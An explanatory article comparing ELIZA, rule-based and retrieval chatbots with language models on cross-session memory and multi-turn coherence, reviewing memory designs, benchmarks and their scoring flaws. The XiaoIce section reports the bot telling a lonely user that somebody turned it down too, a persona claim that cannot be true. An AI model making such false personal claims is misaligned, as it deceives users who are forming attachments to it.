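# Long-run conversational memory and emotional intelligence in language models, compared with earlier chatbots

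## How earlier chatbots and language models handle a conversation

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. ELIZA, usually considered the first, ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. For decades afterwards, most chatbots were rule-based, meaning that they answered from rules, scripts or decision trees that people had written. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the other chatbots in wide use today run on language models, which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to converse.

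Many users credit language models with abilities that earlier chatbots seemed to lack. The models appear to follow a conversation over days or months, catch an allusion to a film or a proverb, and answer a miserable message in a fitting tone. Answering in a fitting tone is part of emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions. Researchers can judge this ability by a program's performance without settling whether the program feels anything. Experiments must determine how far these abilities go and whether they help a chatbot persuade or deceive its user. Those experiments are easier to understand if one knows how each kind of program turns a message into a reply.

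### ELIZA

A user of ELIZA typed a sentence or two on a typewriter connected to a shared mainframe and pressed the carriage return twice. The typewriter then printed ELIZA's answer on the same paper. Weizenbaum (1966) kept the program separate from its script, a list of keywords and rules that the program read in as data, so anyone could give it a new subject or language without changing the code. Scripts soon existed in Welsh and German. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who study the papers Weizenbaum left at MIT, count at least five versions of ELIZA, along with scripts for mathematics tutoring and psychiatric research.

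DOCTOR, the script that made ELIZA famous, imitates a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers by turning the patient's statements back into prompts. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking, and so supplies the intelligence that the program lacks.

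For each message, the program reads the words from left to right and looks each one up in the script's dictionary of keywords. It also swaps certain words wherever they occur, so "my" becomes "your", "me" becomes "you", and "you" becomes "I". Keywords can have ranks, and the highest-ranking keyword in the message determines the reply. Weizenbaum explained the need for ranks with the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me", in which both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If "I" ranks higher, the reply merely echoes the sentence. If "everybody" ranks higher, the program can print "Who in particular are you thinking of", on the theory that people who speak of everybody usually have somebody in mind. When the program reaches a comma or a full stop (or, in the surviving code, the word "but"), it discards everything before that point if it has found no keyword yet, and everything after it if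 it has.

The governing keyword has a list of patterns, called decomposition rules, that split a sentence into numbered pieces. In the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), each 0 stands for any number of words. Ignoring the pronoun swap, this pattern splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule then builds the reply. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) inserts the third piece to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If a pattern doesn't fit, the program tries the next one on the list. Most patterns have several reassembly rules, and the program uses them all before repeating one.

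Weizenbaum printed the whole DOCTOR script, so a reader can work through an exchange by hand. One line in his published dialogue is "Well, my boyfriend made me come here."

1. "Well" is not a keyword, and a comma follows it before any keyword has turned up. The program deletes both.
2. "My" is a keyword of rank 2, and the script swaps it for "your". "Me" becomes "you" but has no rules of its own. No other word is in the dictionary, so "my" governs, and the text now reads "your boyfriend made you come here".
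3. The first pattern under "my" is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0). It needs a word after "your" that the script tags as a family member, such as "mother" or "wife". "Boyfriend" has no such tag, and the pattern fails.
4. The second pattern is (0 YOUR 0), which fits. Its first piece is empty, its second is "your", and its third is "boyfriend made you come here".
5. The first reassembly rule for that pattern is (YOUR 3). The machine types YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

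This looks like a therapist's invitation to go on. The script contains little else about fathers besides the tag. If the user had written "father", the tag would have matched, and the first rule in line would have produced "Tell me more about your family".

ELIZA also keeps a small store of earlier remarks. When "my" is the keyword that determines the reply to a message, the program also fits a copy of the message to one of four templates and adds the result to a queue. One template begins "Does that have anything to do with the fact that" and continues with the user's own words, pronouns swapped. If a later message contains no keyword, the program prints the oldest sentence in the queue and deletes it, provided that an internal counter is in the right state and the queue is not empty. Otherwise, it prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on." In the published dialogue, the user types only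 "Bullies." twelve messages after the remark about the boyfriend, and the program responds with a question about whether the bullies have something to do with him.

The program's link between bullying and the boyfriend remark is the best moment in the dialogue, but its cause is disappointingly simple. The program produced the link with a counter, a queue and one of four templates. Weizenbaum wrote that it chose the template at random, but Hay reports in *A Certain Counting Mechanism* that the choice in the recovered code depends on a number computed from the last word of the user's message. For the boyfriend remark, that word is "here".

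*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) divides the algorithm into local pattern matching and long-term memory, though "long-term" here means at most part of a single continuous conversation. This memory contributed little to Weizenbaum's dialogue. Apart from the reply to "Bullies", he wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), any continuity that a reader finds in the dialogue is an illusion, because each line answers only the message just before it. The same paper describes a partial remedy. A rule in the newer version could set up a local context, so that "maybe" counted as a "no" after one question and as a "yes" after another.

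The published dialogue should be read with some caution, because Berry and Ciston (2024) found earlier versions in the archive, some edited by hand. In one from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, where the printed text has her mother. The program's replies are better supported. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, ran the recovered code on an emulated IBM 7094 in December 2024. When they gave it the published script and the user's published messages, it reproduced the conversation except in two places, both of which depend on a function missing from the surviving version.

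In Weizenbaum's 1967 account, his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He retold the story in a 1976 book and concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for this tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words resemble those of someone who understands.

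Later writers have often confused the secretary with the "young lady" of the published dialogue. Berry and Ciston at first considered whether the women in Weizenbaum's accounts might be fictional or composites, but in August 2024 they reported that they knew the secretary's name with a high degree of certainty. Even so, the story is one man's recollection of one user. A person may want privacy because she feels that the machine understands her, or simply because she doesn't want her employer reading over her shoulder.

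Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that the test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told. ELIZA failed this test because it discarded nearly every input. Weizenbaum imagined a successor that would slowly build a model of the person. If a man said that he was not married and later mentioned his wife, the program should tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced, while allowing that he might be confused. This is still a decent description of long-run conversational memory, which requires a program to keep the right remarks, connect them with later ones and detect when they conflict.

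### Pattern libraries, decision trees and stored replies

The most direct way to improve on ELIZA was to write more rules. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about fifty keywords. A.L.I.C.E., which Richard Wallace released in 1995, grew to tens of thousands of hand-written patterns, each with its own reply, and won the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots, three times. Its rules could use the program's previous line and the current topic, and could store details such as the user's name or home town in named slots. ChatScript, a later language for writing such bots, automatically saves the user's state between exchanges and has a special kind of rule for lines the bot produces when the user has asked nothing. These features let bots handle more kinds of message, but a person still had to foresee each kind and write something for it.

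Decision trees gave designers more control over a conversation but limited what it could cover. Each prepared question has a set of expected answers, and each answer leads to the next prepared question. An early example is a teaching script by Edwin Taylor of MIT, reprinted by Weizenbaum, which quizzes a student on how to synchronise a clock in New York with one in San Francisco and picks each question according to the student's last answer. Woebot, a therapy app that appeared in 2017, applied much the same plan to exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Writers prepared the bot's lines in advance, and users often tapped a button instead of typing. Such a program stores its place in the tree and whatever answers its designers decided to record. It can keep a daily mood rating for months, so memory across sessions is not in itself new, but it cannot keep a remark that nobody planned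 for.

Companion bots used a third method, choosing replies from sentences that already existed. The best-documented is XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in May 2014. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) contrasts early chatbots, which aimed to pass for human in a test, with social chatbots, which it describes as serving needs for communication, affection and belonging. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains how the system worked. It first rewrote the user's message so that it made sense alone, for instance by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. Classifiers then labelled the topic, the user's intent, the user's opinion and one of five types of emotion. Heuristics turned these labels into a specification for the reply, which also had to suit XiaoIce's persona (the character that a chatbot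 presents), a warm and funny eighteen-year-old girl. The system then searched a database of past exchanges for up to 400 candidate replies, added candidates from other sources and ranked them. By 2018, 70 percent of XiaoIce's replies came from its own earlier conversations with users.

XiaoIce's working memory held the current conversation and its labels, and was empty at the start of every session. A separate user profile, with entries such as age, interests and occupation, lasted from session to session. Zhou and colleagues reproduce excerpts from one man's chats over about two months. He begins by testing the bot's functions, moves on to a manga he likes, and by the seventy-first session is reporting that a woman has just turned him down. XiaoIce replies that somebody turned it down today as well, which fits its persona but cannot be true of a program. His attachment grew over those weeks,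 although XiaoIce carried over at most a short profile of him between sessions.

### How a language model produces a reply

Some of XiaoIce's candidate replies came from a neural network that composed them one word at a time, each word chosen by its probability given the words before it. Language models run on the same principle at a vastly larger scale. Their unit is the token, often a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the turn. The probability of a whole reply made up of the tokens r₁ to rₙ is therefore a product:

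P(reply | transcript) = P(r₁ | transcript) × P(r₂ | transcript, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | transcript, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

While XiaoIce's network worked from one rewritten message and a list of labels, a language model works from the transcript, which is the entire conversation so far, including the model's own replies. The software supplies the whole transcript again at every turn. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation for each new token draw on any earlier token. Engineers store intermediate results to avoid repeating the arithmetic, but this only speeds up the calculation. The context window is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take into account when it writes a reply. In current models it is hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. When a conversation exceeds this limit, the software has to cut or summarise part of the transcript.

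If the user of the 1966 dialogue typed "Bullies." to a language model, her earlier remarks about her boyfriend, her father being afraid of everybody and men always bugging her would still be in the transcript. Any of them could raise or lower the probability of each word in the reply. The model can connect them to "Bullies." without a counter being in the right state, but no rule makes it do so. ELIZA's script always shows why it made such a connection or didn't, whereas the model has no script to check.

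The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting each next token. The text includes novels, film dialogue, advice columns and arguments on internet forums, so it contains a good deal of cultural reference and emotional talk. After this stage, the model continues documents, and it may well follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. The second stage turns it into a conversational partner. Developers train it on examples of good replies, then people or other models compare alternative replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. The resulting model writes the sort of answer that its raters liked, which can be because the answer was accurate, was warm or agreed with them.

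A company that builds a product on a language model can also set a persona, typically by placing plain-language instructions before the user's first message. For example, it might write that the assistant is a patient Spanish tutor with a certain name who never discusses politics. Users usually do not see these instructions. The model processes them again at each turn, as ordinary tokens alongside everything else in the context window. Microsoft's engineers had to define XiaoIce's character in a profile and filter a database to match it, whereas a company today can change a character by editing a paragraph.

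A conversation does not change the model's weights, so after a three-hour exchange about a user's divorce the model is exactly what it was before. When the user opens a new session, the context window contains the instructions and nothing about the divorce. The company may later use its logs as training data, but that changes the model for everyone and is not a dependable record of one person. *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, by the science writer Gleick, quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins's remark that a new Claude is born whenever somebody starts a conversation. It also quotes advertising for Character.AI, a companion service, which promises bots that "hear you, understand you, and remember you". Dawkins's remark describes the model by itself. The advertisement can only be true of a larger system that includes a memory system, which is software that stores material from past sessions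 and puts some of it back into the context window. A user who says that a chatbot remembers her is talking about the model and the memory system together, and if the chatbot forgets her, either one may be the cause.

### Three senses of "differ"

Whether language models differ from earlier chatbots depends on what one compares: mechanisms, measured performance or effects on people. Mechanisms are where a reply comes from and what information can influence it. In this respect, language models differ from ELIZA about as much as they could, but XiaoIce, with its retrieved sentences and small neural generator, sits between the two, so it is hard to date the change to a particular year. Measured performance includes how often a system recalls a fact from an earlier session, explains a joke correctly or recognises that a message is sarcastic. Effects on people include whether they feel understood,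 come back, confide more or change their minds.

Evidence that two systems differ in mechanism, test scores or effect on people does not establish that they differ in the other two. A model with the whole transcript in its context window may still overlook the sentence that matters, so a better mechanism does not guarantee a better score. The reaction of Weizenbaum's secretary to ELIZA suggests that a simple mechanism can have a strong effect on a person. Measures can also diverge within a single product, as they did for XiaoIce. When Microsoft added a module that tracked users' emotions and shaped replies to fit them, Zhou and colleagues saw no significant change in average conversation length, their main measure of success, but the number of active users on the test platform rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. They give no matching figure for users without the module,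 so the growth may have had other causes. Neither figure measures whether XiaoIce had become better at recognizing what its users felt.

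## Remembering what a person said weeks ago

Suppose a user tells a chatbot in March that she is vegetarian. In June, while asking about trains to the coast, she mentions that she has started eating fish. In September she opens a new session and asks for dinner ideas. A good reply would include fish and leave out meat.

To produce that reply, a system must first fit both remarks, or some record of them, in its context window. It must then find them among everything else she has typed since the spring. Finally, it must use them correctly, treating the June remark as lifting the ban on fish but not the ban on meat. A system can succeed at one step and fail at the next, although people tend to call all three "memory". For example, a model that can repeat both remarks on request may still leave fish out of its suggestions.

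### How many days of chat fit in a million tokens

A context window of one million tokens holds about a year of chats for someone who starts one a day. This estimate uses session lengths from *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tests chatbot memory on long histories of requests to an assistant. About 50 of its sessions come to 115,000 tokens and 500 come to about 1.5 million, so a session averages between 2,300 and 3,000 tokens and the window holds roughly 330 to 430 sessions. Someone who starts three chats a day would fill it in 110 to 145 days, and a heavy user who starts twenty a day would fill it in two to three weeks.

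March to September is about 180 days, so the vegetarian's history would just about fit if she started two chats a day. Pasting long documents into a chat would fill the space much faster.

### Feeding in the full history

The simplest design saves the full text of every session instead of keeping a separate store of memories. When the user opens a new session, the software puts all the old text before her message, in order and with dates. In September the model receives the March remark, the June remark and several hundred unrelated exchanges, and has to identify which are relevant to dinner.

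When a history outgrows the context window, the system usually drops the oldest part first, which can leave the model with an incomplete record of a fact that has changed. If a user said in March that they don't eat meat and in June that they had started eating fish, a model that has lost the March session knows only about the fish and may well suggest chicken. Once the June session is gone too, it may suggest steak. Keeping the whole history in the window is also expensive, because even a short question is sent with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

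A model can fail to use information from a chat history even when the whole history fits in its context window. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, only the sessions that contained the answer, it got 87 percent of the questions right. When they gave it the full history of 115,000 tokens, it got 61 percent. The model had the necessary sentences both times, so the surrounding chats must account for the difference.

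Newer models cope better. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EverMemBench*, simulated a year of group chat in each of five workplace projects, at about a million tokens per project. With a whole project in its window, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 98 percent of the questions about a single fact. It also answered every multiple-choice question about which of several successive decisions was still in force, which is close to the vegetarian's problem. Its score fell to 27 percent on questions that required it to combine remarks from different people or groups. When the researchers handed it just the relevant passages, it got 88 percent of those right. The model could do the reasoning but could not reliably collect the pieces. (The paper's abstract attaches the lower figure to models that had the evidence in hand, which its own results contradict.)

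### Rolling summaries

In a second design, a language model keeps a short summary of the user and updates it after each session, using the new conversation. At the start of the next session, the software puts only the summary into the context window. Some versions keep a list of separate facts instead of prose. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, used a version that takes notes after every exchange. When the notes pass 30,000 tokens, another model compresses them to 15,000.

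Suppose a system's running summary of a user lists her as "vegetarian" in March. In June, during a session mostly about trains, she mentions in passing that she now eats fish. The model that writes the summary has to pick out that remark as important. If it doesn't, she stays listed as a strict vegetarian until she brings the matter up again. If it replaces "vegetarian" with "eats fish", the summary is true but no longer records that she avoids meat. It should say something like "vegetarian, but has eaten fish since June". A later compression might still drop half of that, and the system can't check her original words unless it has also kept the transcript.

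Wu and colleagues saw both kinds of mistake in commercial products in August 2024. They built short chat histories of three to six sessions with ChatGPT and with Coze, another assistant that stored facts about its users, then asked 97 questions in new sessions. Coze often failed to record what the user revealed indirectly, and ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on. Running on GPT-4o, Coze answered 33 percent of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 58 percent. GPT-4o answered 92 percent correctly when given the same sessions in full. The histories were short enough to fit in the model's context, so the loss came from the memory systems.

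In a separate experiment, the same researchers found that replacing the original text with summaries or extracted facts lowered accuracy overall, but extracted facts helped with questions that drew on several sessions. For example, if a user has mentioned four musical instruments in four chats, a program can count them more easily from a list of extracted facts.

### Retrieval by similarity

The third design keeps the original text and looks up a few pieces of it when they seem relevant. Software first cuts the history into pieces, such as single exchanges. An embedding model, which is a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When the user sends a message, the system turns that into a vector too and compares it with each stored one. The usual measure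 is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a memory's vector m:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths leaves only direction to affect the score. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. The system ranks the memories by this score and adds the text of the k highest to the context window along with the user's message.

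This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds or more. The September request for dinner ideas is (3, 4), the March exchange is (4, 3), and the June exchange is (12, 5).

- March: (3×4 + 4×3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- June: (3×12 + 4×5) / (5 × 13) = 56/65 ≈ 0.86

The June exchange scores lower because most of it is about trains. If k is 5 and four other chats about cooking also score above 0.86, the model receives the March remark but not the June one. It then gives an answer that is careful and personal but outdated. The formula doesn't account for dates or for whether one statement cancels another.

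Raising k would bring in the June exchange, along with more clutter. Tavakoli and colleagues tried values of 5, 10, 15 and 20, and got the best results at 15 and slightly worse ones at 20. In *Back to Basics*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that clutter can harm answers. On a test where most questions depended on a single past session, answers based only on the right session scored 21 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer, while answers based only on irrelevant sessions scored 5. To address this, they ranked each session by its best-matching exchange, so that one relevant remark in a long chat about something else would not be lost in an average. This put 69 percent of the needed sessions in the top three, compared with 57 percent for the best rival method.

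Other remedies attach dates to the memories. In LongMemEval, a model inferred a time range from questions such as "Which restaurant did you recommend last weekend?" and the system searched only that range, which improved retrieval by 7 to 11 percent on questions about time. This would not help the vegetarian, whose request for dinner ideas mentions neither a date nor her diet. The system must infer that diet matters. Hu and colleagues describe this kind of gap as a main weakness of similarity search, which can miss the connection between a question about restaurants and a colleague's dietary restriction from weeks earlier.

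Whether retrieval beats the full history seems to depend on the model. At one million tokens, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.15 out of 1 on questions about revised facts when Tavakoli and colleagues gave it everything, and 0.34 with retrieval. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 0.11 to 0.28. A combined design, with retrieval, running notes and the most recent exchanges, did better still on average across all kinds of question. In EverMemBench, by contrast, the stronger Gemini 3 Flash averaged 73 percent with the full history and between 52 and 62 percent with five different memory systems. Retrieval had removed material that the model could have used. (The best of the five, EverMemOS, comes from the company where most of the paper's authors work.)

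### What the benchmarks contain

LoCoMo is the oldest of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers now quote for long-term memory. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They gave language models invented personalities and life events and had them converse in pairs over as many as 35 sessions, and then people corrected the transcripts. Researchers now generally use ten of these conversations. The usual question set has 841 questions that need one passage, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 that also need general knowledge (*AMA*, 2026). The full set has 1,986 questions, but *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) follows the usual practice of leaving out the adversarial ones.

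LongMemEval is closer to the way people use an assistant. Its simulated user reveals facts in passing, such as by asking about insurance for a car she has just bought. The questions test whether a system can extract a detail, combine facts from different sessions, reason about dates, replace an outdated fact, and decline to answer when the user never supplied the information.

BEAM, the benchmark in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, has much longer histories. Each follows one simulated user through a continuous story, because unrelated chats joined together are easy to tell apart. BEAM tests ten abilities, including putting events in order and noticing when the user has contradicted herself. No model scored above 0.06 out of 1 on contradictions at any history length, with or without a memory system. EverMemBench adds many speakers, so a system must track who said what in which group.

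*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents Memora, which tests memory of information that changes. It simulates ten professionals whose preferences, activities and goals shift over a week, a month or three months. In the three-month version, each person's history includes about 1,170 additions, revisions and deletions. In remembering tasks, the model recalls stored material, such as a project summary that has grown over several sessions. In reasoning tasks, it works out something like the money left in a food budget, and in recommending tasks, it suggests a film or book that suits the person's current taste.

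| Benchmark | Histories | Length of each | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 10 conversations between two speakers | about 16,600 tokens | 1,540 in usual use |
| LongMemEval | one assembled for each question | 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens | 500 |
| BEAM | 100 conversations with an assistant | 100,000 to 10 million tokens | 2,000 |
| EverMemBench | 5 workplace projects | about 1 million tokens | more than 1,000 |
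| Memora | 10 simulated users | about 155, 615 or 1,990 sessions | 600 |

### Scores above 90 and scores near 20

Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026), published by a company that sells a memory system, reports that the company's product scored 92.5 percent on LoCoMo and 94.4 percent on LongMemEval. Two rivals, Zep and ZeroMemory, claim 94.7 and 96.1 percent on LoCoMo. But Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, from the company behind Memora, reports that the strongest systems score only in the low 20s out of 100 when they have to remember three months of conversation.

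That statement underrates memory systems. In the full results, language models without a memory system scored between 17 and 23 on the three-month remembering tasks. Of the six memory systems, A-Mem scored 41 and LangMem 39, though two others scored 20 or below. Uddin and colleagues paired all six with GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model than the ones they tested alone, so the systems might score higher with stronger models. But 41 is still less than half of what vendors report on LoCoMo.

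Most of the gap comes from how much evidence the questions require. According to Uddin and colleagues, 94 percent of LoCoMo's questions need evidence from at most two sessions. A three-month Memora question needs evidence from 28 sessions on average, with about 15 revisions or deletions. A LoCoMo conversation also fits easily into any current context window, but Memora's three-month histories do not, so a model without a memory system has no access to much of the history it is tested on.

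Memora also marks more strictly. Each question has a list of current facts that the answer should reflect and a list of outdated ones that it should avoid. The score is

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

where MPA is the share of current facts that the answer reflects, FAA is the share of outdated facts that it avoids, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of facts on both lists. Suppose the vegetarian asked for quick dinners, and the marking scheme says that the answer should offer fish, leave out meat and be quick to cook, and should not treat her as a strict vegetarian. A reply with three fast lentil recipes "since you don't eat fish" satisfies two of the three positive items and fails the negative one. MPA is 2/3, FAA is 0 and λ is 1/4, so the score is 0.67 − 0.25, or about 0.42. A test that checked only for the right facts would give 0.67.

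The penalty for outdated facts explains only part of the low scores. Averaged over the three kinds of task, A-Mem's three-month score is 27, and without the penalty it would be 40. GPT-5.2 would rise only from 26 to 31. Uddin and colleagues also read 75 wrong answers from the best memory systems. Retrieving only some of the necessary pieces caused most of these errors, including 18 of the 25 in remembering and all 25 in reasoning. Outdated facts caused errors mainly in recommending, where they accounted for 16 of 25.

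As the history grew from a week to three months, the penalty for outdated facts increased for memory systems, because they kept the old facts and continued to retrieve them. The penalty shrank for models without a memory system, because the old facts had dropped out of the context window along with the rest of the older history.

Genies later tested four newer models without memory systems, all since superseded: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They scored between 13 and 25 on three-month remembering. On reasoning, every model scored zero in every run except Claude Fable 5, which got a few points in two of its six runs. Scores were higher on recommending, where GPT-5.5 reached 73. The test covered only one of ten simulated users, so small differences between the models mean little, but the results give no sign that better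 general-purpose models had solved the problem on their own.

Direct questions about facts also don't show how unevenly models use the information they have. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) adds cases in which an earlier remark should affect a later answer even though the two have no obvious link, as with the vegetarian's dinner. As the conversations grew longer, recall of simple facts held steady while performance on these cases fell sharply. In *EvolMem*, Shen, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that the better model on one memory task can be the worse one on another. GPT-5.1 scored 76 percent on retrieving information from past sessions and 15 percent on continuing to follow a user's earlier instructions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 58 and 84 percent.

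### How far to trust the numbers

*We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 wrong entries among the 1,540 in LoCoMo's answer key, or 6.4 percent. One names a Ferrari model that never appears in the conversation, and 24 attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. A system that answered every question correctly should therefore score about 93.6 percent, but two of the vendors claim higher scores.

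The grading is also lenient. LoCoMo and similar benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that compares each answer with the key. penfieldlabs wrote deliberately wrong but on-topic answers, and the usual judge accepted 63 percent of them. It caught about 89 percent of wrong names and dates but accepted most vague answers. This favours a system that finds the right conversation but extracts nothing specific from it. Some LLM judges are more accurate. Memora uses three judges from different companies to answer single yes-or-no questions, and their majority answer matched human graders 88 percent of the time. LongMemEval's judge matched human graders over 97 percent of the time.

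Vendors testing their own products choose the answering model, the judge and the details of retrieval, so their results differ. ByteRover, a competitor, measured Zep at 75.1 percent on LoCoMo and Mem0 at 66.9. Mem0 attributes its low figure to an older version of its software and warns that none of the published scores come from the same set-up. Mem0 scored 20 on three-month remembering in Memora's results, though probably also in an earlier version and with a weak answering model. Mem0 itself reports lower scores on harder tests, with 64.1 percent on BEAM at one million tokens and 48.6 percent at ten million. Those figures are probably a better guide than the 92.5 to how its system would handle years of chat.

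The remaining criticism of all five benchmarks is that language models wrote most or all of the conversations. Uddin and colleagues argue that real users are harder to follow because they contradict themselves and change their minds without saying so, and that a system that fails in simulation is therefore unlikely to succeed with real users. That is plausible, but their simulated users also hold about 22 sessions a day and add, change or delete something in memory about 13 times a day, which few people would do. Three months of a typical user's conversations might contain less to track than Memora's but be more ambiguous, and no one has yet measured how much either difference matters.

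### What ChatGPT now stores

ChatGPT's memory has changed since the tests of August 2024, when it kept a list of "saved memories", separate facts it had noted about the user. In April 2025 OpenAI let it draw on past chats as well. A background process called "dreaming" picks out material from the chat history. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes the additions as "insights" gathered from past chats to improve future ones. An update in January 2026 made it better at finding specific details in old conversations, and it now lists the chats it used as sources, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (2026). The product therefore combines something like a rolling summary with something like retrieval.

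In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a new version of dreaming. Thurrott (2026) quotes the company's admission that saved memories "often became stale", had to be updated by users and could contradict one another. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026) reports that the new version revises memories automatically as time passes. The new version also writes a summary that the user can read. The Decoder describes a page with headings such as work, hobbies, travel and education, where a user can correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again.

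OpenAI (2026) judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries information forward, follows preferences (such as the user being vegetarian) and stays current. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent. Like Mem0's figures, these come from a vendor testing its own product, but they are less flattering, since ChatGPT still failed to follow users' preferences in more than a quarter of the test cases.

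OpenAI tells users that their past chats remain when they turn memory off, and that ChatGPT may form new memories from those chats if they turn it back on. It also says ChatGPT may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations while memory is off.

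## Staying consistent through a long conversation

Coherence means keeping the task, the commitments and the persona steady over many turns. A model can lose coherence even when its recall is intact. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to reply only in Spanish and find it replying in English an hour later. If she asks what she requested at the start, it still correctly answers that she wanted Spanish.

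In the memory experiments, GPT-5.1 was far better at finding old information than at continuing to follow old instructions. Similarly, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models answered direct questions in keeping with an assigned character but showed less and less of that character in ordinary conversation.

Rule-based chatbots have little trouble staying consistent. ELIZA applies the same script to the hundredth message as to the first, and Woebot couldn't leave an exercise partway through unless its writers had added a branch for that. With a language model, an instruction from the first minute competes with everything either side has written since, including the model's own mistakes.

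### Revealing a task piece by piece

The best-known experiments on coherence are in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). People often start with a vague request and fill in the details later, whereas most benchmarks put everything in one message. To compare the two, the researchers split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards" that each add one piece of information. For example, one instruction is to make a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. In the sharded version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then for Taylor Swift, then for some Maroon 5 as well, then for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift, and finally for the remaining 15 minutes to be Maroon 5.

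The researchers prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: writing Python code, querying a database, operating software tools (as in the playlist example), solving school maths problems, captioning a table and summarising a set of documents. GPT-4o mini simulated the user. It revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation, for instance to answer a question from the model under test. The model under test was not told that more information would follow. Software extracted and graded each answer it attempted. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the shards ran out, and the model was scored on its best attempt, so it had several chances in the sharded version but only one with the complete instruction.

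Even so, all 15 models did worse on all six tasks when the instruction came in pieces. The average relative drop was 39 percent over more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 97 to 73 out of 100 on code and from 93 to 46 on database queries. Rewording the instruction explains little of the drop, because models kept 95 percent of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message.

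Models often answered too early. After the first message about a playlist, a model may choose the artists itself and deliver all 35 minutes. When the user then mentions Taylor Swift, it patches this draft instead of starting again. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too much on their own earlier wrong answers, which made later answers bloated. They also found that models gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between. Longer replies did more harm because they contained more assumptions. This may be why o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer and whose replies were a third longer, did no better than the other models. A decision tree for playlists would be far less flexible, but it would ask for the artists and the lengths before playing anything.

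### Aptitude and unreliability

A model's replies vary at random, so Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each version. From the scores S₁ to S_N, they computed three figures:

- average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly what the model achieves on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Here are ten invented scores for each of two models:

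| | Ten scores, in order | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30, 30, 45, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 90 | 65.5 | 90 | 90 − 30 = 60 |
| Model Y | 60, 60, 62, 64, 65, 66, 67, 69, 71, 71 | 65.5 | 71 | 71 − 60 = 11 |

The averages are identical, but Model X does excellent work on some runs and fails badly on others, while Model Y is mediocre every time.

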